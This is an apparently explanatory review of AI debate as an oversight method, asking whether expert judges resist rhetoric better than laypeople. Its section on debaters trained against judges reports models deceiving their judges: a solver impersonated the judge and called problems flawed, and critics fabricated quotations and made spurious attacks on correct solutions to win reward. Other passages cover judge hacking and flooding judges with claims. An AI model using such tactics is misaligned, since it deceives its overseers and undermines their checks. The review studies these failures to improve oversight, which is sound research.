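Court judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence, so they regularly have to assess work from fields they never trained in. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*, asked judges in Florida about a psychological study offered as evidence in a harassment case. The researchers varied whether the study was sound or had a basic flaw, such as a missing control group, and whether it had passed peer review. Neither difference had a reliable effect on whether the judges would admit the evidence.

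They weren't swayed by the prestige of peer review, but they also failed to act on a flaw that a psychologist should spot at once. In this they were much like the coin-tosser, who ignores every cue. Their skill at weighing legal arguments evidently did not give them the knowledge needed to evaluate an experiment.

Knowing which questions belong to the law can also help only up to a point. Kahan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Redding and Reppucci asked law students and court judges about research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The students' political views affected whether they would admit the research as evidence, but the judges' views did not. However, political views predicted both groups' answers about whether the research should settle the death penalty's constitutionality. Kahan and colleagues defend the court judges on the grounds that the constitutional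 question involves moral judgements that the law leaves open. That may be a fair defence of a court, but the finding is still a warning for debate judges, because the court judges' answers depended more on their politics for one question about the research than for the other.

### Specialists who know too much

Experts may not be reliable even at the centre of their own field. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) followed the predictions of 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends. Specialists were no better at forecasting events in their own area than experts from other areas were. People who explained everything with one big idea did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own specialty, probably because knowing more gave them more ways to make the facts fit.

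This finding shows that a specialist's extra knowledge can add confidence without adding accuracy. But long-range politics is unpredictable, so the finding does not show that specialists misjudge questions that have discoverable answers.

The same can happen just outside a specialty. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how much they knew about a subject such as personal finance, and then how familiar they were with a list of terms, a few of which, such as "annualized credit", were invented. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiar they claimed to be with the invented terms. Warning people that some terms were invented did not remove the tendency. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel knowledgeable, and they then claimed more familiarity with invented places than people who took a harder quiz.

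The quiz experiment changed people's sense of how much they knew without teaching them anything, which suggests that feeling knowledgeable produces the false claims. The participants were not professionals, and someone with tested knowledge of finance might recognise that "annualized credit" means nothing. But experts tend to feel knowledgeable about their subject, and that feeling can extend beyond what they know.

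Just outside their own field, experts could be worse judges than laypeople. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a claim with an impressive but meaningless term. A layperson who has never heard of it may wait for the other side to comment, but a specialist in a neighbouring subject may find it familiar and supply a plausible meaning. When the honest debater then points out that the term means nothing, the specialist has a reason to distrust the honest debater. Nobody seems to have tested this in a debate.

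### A malpractice debate

Many questions need several kinds of expertise. In a hypothetical example, a doctor sends home a patient with a sudden severe headache. Two days later, a scan shows bleeding in the brain, and the patient has a permanent injury. Two AI systems debate whether this was malpractice, and the correct answer is yes.

Whether the patient should win depends on both medicine and law. A competent doctor would have ordered a scan, and the medical evidence suggests a 70% chance that an earlier scan would have prevented the injury. That is enough in most American civil cases, where the patient only has to show that the doctor's mistake more likely than not caused the harm.

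A physician judging this debate can't easily be fooled about scans. The dishonest debater may therefore concede that the doctor should have ordered one, but argue that causation is unproven because no trial has shown a benefit from earlier treatment at the usual level of statistical significance. Physicians hear this argument all the time, and it is a good reason not to announce a discovery in a medical journal, but it applies the wrong test for a civil court. Because "causation" sounds medical, the physician may not notice that the question is now a legal one.

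The percentages below are invented, and show how often each judge would side with the honest debater if the debate turned on that step.

| Disputed step | Physician | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Would a competent doctor have ordered a scan? | 90% | 60% |
| Would an earlier scan probably have prevented the injury? | 90% | 60% |
| How sure does the court have to be that it would have? | 60% | 90% |
| Average | 80% | 70% |
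| Step chosen by the dishonest debater | 60% | 60% |

The physician looks like the better choice if disputes are spread evenly across the steps. That advantage disappears, and could even reverse, once the dishonest debater can choose which step to dispute. If the physician is so used to the scientific standard that they accept the bad legal argument 60% of the time, their accuracy on the chosen step falls to 40%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

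The honest debater can quote the legal standard, and a physician who realises the question is legal may well accept it. The danger is greatest when the physician is too confident to listen.

### How narrow a domain has to be

"Medicine" is too broad a domain for choosing the judge in this debate, and "law" would be too broad for choosing someone to set a prison sentence. Irving and Askell caution that expertise often fails to transfer between fields. The same is true within a field, so a professional qualification is weak evidence that someone can judge a particular kind of step. A better check would be to give candidates steps of that kind with an irrelevant detail varied, as Kahan and colleagues did, and to include some steps with known answers, which Kahan and colleagues could not do.

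One remedy is to send each disputed step to a judge who specialises in it. In the example, the physician would decide the first two steps and the lawyer the third, and accuracy would be 90% whichever step the dishonest debater chose to dispute. But that question would then need two experts, and a question about a bridge collapse or a new drug might need five.

Splitting the question also means someone has to decide which expert judges each step. The dishonest debater would want the physician to rule on whether causation was proven, and could present it as a purely medical matter. Whoever assigns the steps needs some knowledge of both fields to recognize that this is misleading. Some steps can't be split at all. Whether a tired doctor on a crowded ward acted reasonably depends on both what doctors can manage in those conditions and what the law expects of them, and a judge who understands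 only one of these could be misled about the other.

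## Debate experiments and what they show about knowledgeable judges

None of the debate experiments described here compares specialists with laypeople while varying a presentation cue. The one experiment that varied such cues had only lay judges. Others measured how well judges could answer before the debate, which is evidence about their knowledge, but did not vary presentation. The evidence on expert judges in debate is therefore indirect.

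Two well-known experiments are less relevant to domain expertise than they look. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. (The "experts" in the first title are the debaters.) Debate helped these judges, but they lacked the text rather than the training to understand it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the passage too, so part of the benefit probably came from debaters finding the relevant evidence. A specialist judging a question in their own field often has the facts already and has to decide whether the reasoning is sound.

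### Four kinds of rhetoric in a detective story

Liu and colleagues built 68 debates from four short detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had thought guilty. Each side set the scene, argued its case and then replied to its opponent, without inventing any facts. The judges read the debates but not the stories.

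Each story had one plain debate and sixteen altered ones. In an altered debate, one side used one of four kinds of rhetoric in its argument and rebuttal, while the other side's speeches stayed the same. The side using rhetoric was the one accusing the culprit in half the altered debates and the one accusing the innocent suspect in the other half. Liu and colleagues recruited the 369 judges online. Each judge decided one debate and earned a bonus for a correct decision.

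| Rhetoric | What the side did | Shift towards that side | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept using facts from the opening to frame the case | 9.2 points | .105 |
| Fallacies | Relied on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 points | .201 |
| Jargon | Used legal or forensic terms that added nothing | 7.2 points | .201 |
| Verbosity | Made the same case at greater length | 11.1 points | .052 |
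| All four together | | 8.6 points | .002 |

The 95% interval for the combined shift runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points. No single kind of rhetoric had a statistically significant effect, but only about 75 people judged each kind, so the experiment can't show which ones work. Two of the four kinds also affected the content of the argument as well as its presentation. The instructions for verbosity called for an additional supporting reason, and a fallacy is a defect in the argument, which a judge with the right training might catch.

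Liu and colleagues first showed each altered debate to six language models and kept it only if the rhetoric persuaded at least one model and dissuaded none. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Some selection is realistic for debate training, though, since training also keeps whatever wins. Training would select much more strongly than this study did, because it involves thousands of rounds against the judges themselves rather than one round of screening on models.

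The questions were hard, which affects how far the result applies to experts. Across all the debates, judges were right only about 52% of the time. Liu and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.37 for the rhetoric, and in the log-odds model that weight would shift judges who were right about 87% of the time only half as much.

Speaking order may matter more than any of the rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an advantage for the first speaker and say their design balanced the order, but each story used only one order. The truthful side spoke first in two stories, where judges were right 72% and 66% of the time, and second in the other two, where they were right 51% and 29%. The second pair of stories may simply have been harder.

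### Noticing the rhetoric

After giving a verdict, the judges answered questions about whether either side had argued in a biased way. In the altered debates, 30% correctly identified the side with the rhetoric. Those judges had chosen that side in their verdicts 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (*p* = .014).

The results don't establish that people who spot rhetoric can resist it. The questions about bias came after the verdict, and someone who has just decided against a side may be more willing to call it biased. Many of the correct identifications could also have been guesses, because 49% of people who judged a plain debate reported bias, nearly as many as the 55% in the altered debates.

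Even if noticing the rhetoric did cause judges to resist it, it did not make them more accurate. Judges who correctly identified which side used the rhetoric decided the debate correctly 52% of the time, and the others 51%. Marking down the side with the rhetoric helps when that side is wrong and hurts when it is right, and in this experiment it was wrong about half the time. A judge who learns only to distrust polished arguments will show a smaller cue effect, or even a reversed one, without being right more often.

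Liu and colleagues also tested whether experience protected judges. They asked judges how much they had judged or taken part in debates, how well they knew detective stories, and how familiar they were with the kind of bias in their debate. None of these consistently reduced the effect of the rhetoric. The estimated odds of choosing the side with the rhetoric did not change with familiarity with the bias (odds ratio 1.00 per point on a seven-point scale, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.14). Judges who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't, though this was one of several comparisons and only just significant (*p* = .048).

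These results are only weak evidence against the idea that domain expertise protects judges. Judges rated their own experience, which nobody tested, and reading many mysteries doesn't give a judge knowledge of a particular case, such as who took a necklace. Liu and colleagues also asked about education and professional roles but report no results for either.

The judges' written explanations are better evidence of what knowledge might do. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. High-heel marks in the carpet point to the thief, while the innocent suspect is a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets. Of the judges who cited physical evidence such as the heel marks to explain their verdict, 85% were right, compared with 25% of those who gave other reasons. Across all four stories, the figures were 77% and 46%, but part of that gap arose because judges mentioned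 physical evidence mostly in the easier stories.

Of the 45 judges who relied on physical evidence and had judged an altered debate, 69% sided with the rhetoric, compared with 62% of everyone who gave an explanation. With so few judges, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%, but there is no sign that looking at the right evidence protected them.

### How large a proper test would have to be

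Running the same experiment on specialists and laypeople would test the idea directly, but it would have to be much bigger. Suppose that rhetoric shifts laypeople by 8.6 points and specialists by half as much, so that the difference to detect is 4.3 points. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points implies a standard error of about 2.9 points from 369 verdicts.
2. For an 80% chance of detecting a 4.3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error of the difference has to be 4.3 / 2.8, or about 1.5 points.
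3. That requires a standard error of about 1.1 points in each group.
4. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of verdicts, so each group needs about seven times as many as Liu and colleagues had, or roughly 2,600.

Leaving out the plain debates would reduce the number of verdicts needed to about 2,100. If experts were completely immune to rhetoric, about 650 verdicts per group would be enough to show it, because the difference between groups would be twice as large as if expertise only halved the effect. An experiment with only 369 verdicts per group would miss a halving about four times in five, so failing to find a difference would provide almost no evidence about whether experts are better protected.

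Each specialist could judge several debates, so 130 specialists judging 20 each would provide 2,600 verdicts. The experiment would need somewhat more, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. Matching difficulty would be harder, since the experimenters would need some questions that specialists get right only slightly more often than chance.

### Judges who start out right or wrong

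A judge who knows the subject usually has an answer before the debate, which can change it for better or worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments outside their expertise. About half started with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two specific statements, such as two accounts of American policy on these aircraft in the 1970s. Those in the main debate condition then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

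Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (*p* = .028) but did not change reliably after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This contrast overstates the evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the percentages imply only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The nine-point difference in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

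People who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more from debate, but this difference was not significant either. If it is real, specialists may gain less than laypeople because they usually start more confident.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges based on their existing beliefs about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. The judges assessed specific factual claims before and after talking to either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or one copy that argued for a randomly chosen side.

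| Judges' prior views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for the other group. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, and the lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

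Holding mainstream views is not the same as having expertise. The two groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, since a correct general belief often doesn't settle a specific question. Someone who rightly believes that masks help may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks.

Mainstream judges often abandoned correct answers when nobody opposed the persuader. When they started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, they stayed right only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. In debate, where the other side defended the correct answer, mainstream judges kept about 87% of their initially correct answers. The opposing debater seems to have protected them better than their own beliefs did.

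Even so, debate could make a very accurate judge worse. After a debate, the mainstream judges abandoned about 13% of their correct answers and corrected about 43% of their wrong ones. This improved their accuracy overall because they had started with many wrong answers. A judge who was right 90% of the time and changed answers at the same rates would lose about 12 points and gain about 4, ending at 82%. At these rates, debate would lower the accuracy of any judge who was right more than 76% of the time beforehand.

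Experts would presumably be harder to talk out of a correct answer than these judges were. But an expert who is right 90% of the time before a debate and corrects 43% of their mistakes after it would become more accurate overall only if they abandoned fewer than about one in 20 of their correct answers.

Language models acting as judges provide a rough test, because many of them start out mostly right. The table shows results from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* for judges that had no instructions about what to believe.

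| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and the loss by Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, were statistically significant. The five larger models all started above 84% accuracy, yet two improved, two barely changed and one, Claude Sonnet 4, got worse, though its loss could be chance (*p* = .068). Initial accuracy therefore doesn't determine how a debate affects a judge. Human experts may hold a correct answer more or less firmly than these models do, so the table is better evidence that knowledgeable judges can lose accuracy than of how often specialists would.

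Beliefs can also shape how a judge reads the debate. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a correct general belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91% to 93%. When they gave it a mistaken one, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. The same arguments apparently strengthened whichever view the judge already had, much as a knowledgeable person who wants to defend an opinion can be better at resisting correction. But debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% when it held mistaken beliefs.

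### What a critic adds to a judge who can check

Elasky and colleagues studied when a second AI system gives a judge useful information. A strong language model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem. A copy of that model, acting as critic, then gave a verdict on the solution and arguments for that verdict, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions using only the first model's defence.

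They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The gains came largely from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions.

The successful and failed pairings differed in how much better the critic was than the judge. In the three successful pairings, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and judges who heard the critic scored within about three points of it. In the two failed pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to gain.

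The more a judge knows, the less a critic can add, which is a problem for the plan to appoint experts. Suppose a critic judges 85% of solutions correctly, a layperson 60% and an expert 80%. If debate brought both judges up to the critic's level, the layperson would gain 25 percentage points and the expert only 5. The two would then be equally accurate, but most of the expert's accuracy would come from expertise rather than debate.

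Elasky and colleagues also found that the judge has to check the critic's claims. They recorded how often the judges' reasoning for a correct verdict included their own working. In the successful pairings, it did at least 78% of the time, with or without a critic. In the failed pairings, judges largely stopped checking when there was a critic. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, did its own working in 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony.

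Expertise should help debate judges because checking an objection is often much easier than finding it. A structural engineer may read a long calculation without noticing that it leaves out the weight of wet soil behind a wall, but can confirm the omission in a minute if a critic points it out. A layperson can only decide whether the critic sounds right. Debate may therefore help experts most on questions where they can't find the flaw themselves but can recognise it when they see it.

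The evidence for this is suggestive. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, and in both failures the critic had no advantage and the judge stopped checking, so the results don't show whether either problem alone would have caused the failure. The judges were language models, and the tasks had answers that a program could verify. The critics were also free to agree with a correct solution. A critic rewarded for winning would have a reason to attack even correct solutions, and a judge who had learned to match the critic's opinion would then tend to reject them.

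Replies between the two sides made almost no difference to the verdict in these experiments. In the successful pairings, a judge who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as with the full debate 94–99% of the time. For experts with limited time, one good objection might be more useful than a long exchange, at least when nobody has trained the critic to mislead them.

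### What debaters learn about their judge

The evidence on judges facing debaters trained against them comes from experiments with language models. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself, and the solver reached about 75% after debate training. People would face a larger gap with a system that knew far more than any specialist, but this gap was enough for the solver to exploit the judge when there was no critic.

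Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The solver also adopted authoritative language and claimed that difficult problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, so the tricks seem to have led the judge to check less, as well as making wrong answers look better.

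Debate training with a word limit largely prevented this. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. It learned to attack even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it received more reward for winning than for agreeing.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The model kept whatever mathematics it had learned but had almost no room to work through a problem. In that respect it was more like a specialist in a hurry than a layperson. The critic that trained against this judge swayed it easily, mainly by bluffing. It made up quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and added bold type and capital letters for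 emphasis.

The comparison suggests that the ability to check protects a judge even against debaters who have adapted to it, but that knowledge gives little protection to a judge who has no time to use it, as theories of persuasion predict. Letting the solver reply to the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy, and the solver was then nearly as accurate as with the unhurried judge. Adding a reply didn't help further when the judge was unhurried. If this carries over to people, longer debates could partly make up for weak judges, though the critic kept bluffing and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations of its own.

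Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives a different reason to want expert judges. They used the correct answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, including when that meant defending the solver. The critic improved slowly. It learned to classify solutions accurately when trained to do that directly, so the obstacle was persuading the judge. The researchers suspect the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent. A judge who could reliably recognise a valid point would make honesty easier to reward, whether or not they were also less susceptible to rhetorical tricks such as capital letters.

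Debate training was less successful in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. The model could already solve most of its problems before training. That may have contributed to the result, because a critic whose opponent is nearly always right has few honest ways to win. Expert judges would also hear mostly false objections in fields where AI systems are already very accurate.

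### Juries and shared errors

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, argue on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests part of this suggestion. When the researchers combined human judges' verdicts into majority votes, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before a debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave confident judges' votes more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

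Panels of language models show why diversity might matter. In groups of seven copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer during discussion 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the correct answer 8.6% of the time. In groups drawn from several models with different assigned personas, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion moved judges towards the correct answer.

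A panel of specialists from one field may resemble the copies more than the mixed group. If so, that would be a reason to include people from neighbouring fields, or to count votes without discussion. But none of these panels faced debaters that had trained against them, which is when shared errors would do the most damage.

### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts who included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. Across four experiments with 18,978 conversations, the AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional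 canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

These experts were persuading, not judging, so their defeat does not show how a specialist would perform as a judge. The conversations were also one-sided, as in consultancy. In a debate, an equally persuasive system would argue for the other answer.

For expert judges, the reason for AI's advantage matters more than the size of that advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found converging evidence that the advantage came from supplying more information quickly. Coaching the experts did not close the gap, but coached experts could match an AI system that had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. This fits the mathematics experiments, where the critic won almost every debate until it had a word limit.

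Specialists' main advantage over laypeople is that they can check technical claims, but a debater can weaken this advantage by making more claims than they have time to check. Suppose a specialist needs two minutes to check a claim and has half an hour for a debate. They can check all of a debater's claims if there are 15, but if there are 60, they have to judge 45 of them by how they sound. A dishonest debater whose false claims are among those 45 doesn't need to deceive the specialist about anything they check. The opponent can point to the false claims, but the specialist then needs time to check the opponent's objections too.

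## Trials that train judges and trials that select them

Debiasing training is meant to help when a judge can't check every claim, so expertise could replace it only if experts also gave less weight to presentation. None of the trials below compares trained laypeople with untrained experts. The closest is a forecasting tournament in which short training made people slightly more accurate, and the forecasters with the best records did much better still. But the researchers chose those forecasters for their results rather than their credentials, and the tournament did not measure resistance to rhetoric.

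### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, a US intelligence research agency began sponsoring a contest in which five university-based groups predicted world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before the end of the year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* how their group, the Good Judgment Project, won the first two years. Its forecasters all had at least a bachelor's degree, in a wide range of fields, and 64% had some postgraduate training.

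The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to receive about 45 minutes of training or none. The more effective of two courses covered probability and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for errors such as overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 most accurate forecasters, about the top 2%, in five elite teams of "superforecasters".

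The scores below are Brier scores, the sum of a forecast's squared errors. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The table shows average scores in the second year, grouped by when people made the forecast.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
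| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training lowered the scores of people working alone by 8–9% (lower is better). Among untrained people, teamwork lowered scores by 17–38%. Superforecasters scored 32–56% lower than trained people in ordinary teams. These averages are only roughly comparable because forecasters chose which questions to answer. When Mellers and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, training, teamwork and elite teams all still had clear benefits.

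The gains also lasted for the eight to ten months after people took the course at the start of a forecasting year, although they could reread the material. If the top 60 forecasters had merely been lucky in the first year, they would have fallen back towards the average in the second. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that top forecasters avoided this decline two years in a row.

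The superforecasters' lead reflected more than selection. None of the top 60 went back to an ordinary team, so the researchers couldn't separate the forecasters' own ability from the benefit of working with each other. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 on regular teams. They came in equal numbers from each of the first year's conditions, so two-thirds of them had already received some training. The project therefore added selection to training and did not test whether selection could replace training.

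*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of 743 of the forecasters, lists political knowledge among the main predictors of accuracy, alongside cognitive ability, open-mindedness, training and teamwork. Choosing forecasters for their political knowledge alone would have ignored the other four.

Debate judges would have less to gain from teamwork than forecasters did. Forecasting teammates helped each other partly by finding and sharing news articles, whereas judges of the same debate all read the same transcript. Forecasters also learned their scores, and the events they predicted were not chosen to mislead them. If the course teaches judges to ask how often similar events happen, a dishonest debater could exploit that by offering a misleading set of examples.

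### Training against named biases

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested training aimed directly at biases. Participants either played a detective game for about an hour or watched a 30-minute video. Both explained three biases and how to counter them, but the game also made players commit the biases, showed them how biased they had been and gave them practice. One experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the fundamental attribution error (attributing behaviour to character when circumstances explain it) and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others). The other covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance to a typical case, and assuming that other people think as one does.

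| Training | Fall in bias immediately | Fall in bias at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

These are large effects for an hour of training, but there was no untrained group. Everyone took similar tests before and after training, so some of the improvement may have come from repeated testing. About a fifth of the people who finished the laboratory session did not complete the follow-up. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable, because Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to one or the other.

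That comparison suggests that a lecture on rhetoric may not be enough to train judges. In the first experiment, people who watched the video improved more at recognising and naming the three biases than people who played the game. Their scores rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while the players' scores rose from 36 to 59. Yet the game reduced players' own bias more than the video reduced viewers'. Similarly, judges in the detective-story debates who correctly spotted the rhetoric were no more accurate than those who did not. The game seems to have worked better because it gave people practice with feedback, though Morewedge and colleagues say that more research is needed to establish the reason.

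None of the six biases was a tendency to be swayed by fluent, confident or technical language. The closest was anchoring, which matters when debaters argue over quantities. Training might still help judges resist rhetoric, since the game reduced forms of confirmation bias that it had not taught, and this improvement was still present eight weeks later. But those were other versions of the same bias, and resisting jargon may require a different skill.

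### An unannounced test

People who have just taken a course on bias may do well on a test because they know what it measures. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), graduate business students in Paris played the first of the two games and, at another time, solved a business case in an ordinary class. Nobody told them the game and the case were connected.

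The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each student ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day, despite a risk of engine failure. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed and another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Only students who compared the two could see that failure was almost certain. Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had (*p* = .022). Sellier and colleagues describe trained students as 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but these percentages imply they were about 19% less likely.

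The students chose their own training sessions, so they were not randomly assigned to groups. Trained students scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, for example, though the difference in decisions remained after adjusting for this. It also remained among students who played within a day of the case, but that comparison included only 50 people. The benefit had not clearly faded among students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63.2% of whom chose to race.

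A more basic problem is that withdrawing was the right choice for every student. Training that only made students more reluctant to race would have looked like better judgement, just as a cue placed only on the true side of a debate can make judges seem more accurate. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the result, and trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing. But showing that students had become better at weighing evidence would require a second version of the case, with data that favoured racing.

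Selecting students by academic ability would apparently not have produced the same benefit, because their grades, business school admission scores and cognitive reflection scores did not predict who would choose to race. The students had all won places on graduate programmes, so their scores probably varied less than the public's would, but expert panels are often chosen from people like them.

### When lessons about AI fall short

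*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial whose participants had both expertise and training. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

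Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

Medical knowledge and 20 hours of instruction together did not make physicians immune to automation bias. The trial does not show that the course failed, because every group of physicians took it. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), describes the purpose as measuring automation bias among physicians. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. As in consultancy, nobody argued for a different diagnosis. Experience may do more than the trial can show, since *Augmentation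 or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists in which experience reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

A lesson can also make people reject good advice. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online training module, describes a trial by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI-literacy lesson did not significantly reduce students' over-reliance on AI but did make them ignore correct recommendations more often. When most advice is right, rejecting more of it can easily make people less accurate. Suppose advice is right four times in five, and a lesson makes people reject an extra 10% of the wrong advice and an extra 5% of the right advice. Over 100 recommendations, they would avoid two mistakes but make four new ones.

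More practical lessons may avoid this. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Some attended a two-hour workshop, where they learned that fluent answers can be wrong. They also practised judging a chatbot's replies and correcting their own questions. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed.

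| Behaviour | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a suggested question that was incomplete | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Used a suggested question that was complete | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete question | 27.9% | 59.2% |

The trained pupils were also better at telling good answers from bad ones, which general distrust would not explain. But whole classes either attended the workshop or did not, and the analysis left out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test. The workshop is the only training described here that clearly warned people about fluency. Even this study did not vary how fluent the answers were, so it doesn't show whether the warning made fluent but wrong answers less convincing.

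### What knowledge and training each change

In the log-odds model used earlier, expertise raises *k*, the judge's grasp of the evidence, while training against rhetoric would lower *b*, the weight the judge gives the cue. The table below assumes that training halves *b*. It gives each judge's accuracy when the cue appears equally often on either side, and when only the dishonest debater uses it.

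| Judge | *k* | *b* | Accuracy, cue on either side | Accuracy, cue on the false side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 0.4 | 0.35 | 59.6% | 51.2% |
| Trained layperson | 0.4 | 0.175 | 59.8% | 55.6% |
| Expert | 2 | 0.35 | 87.6% | 83.9% |
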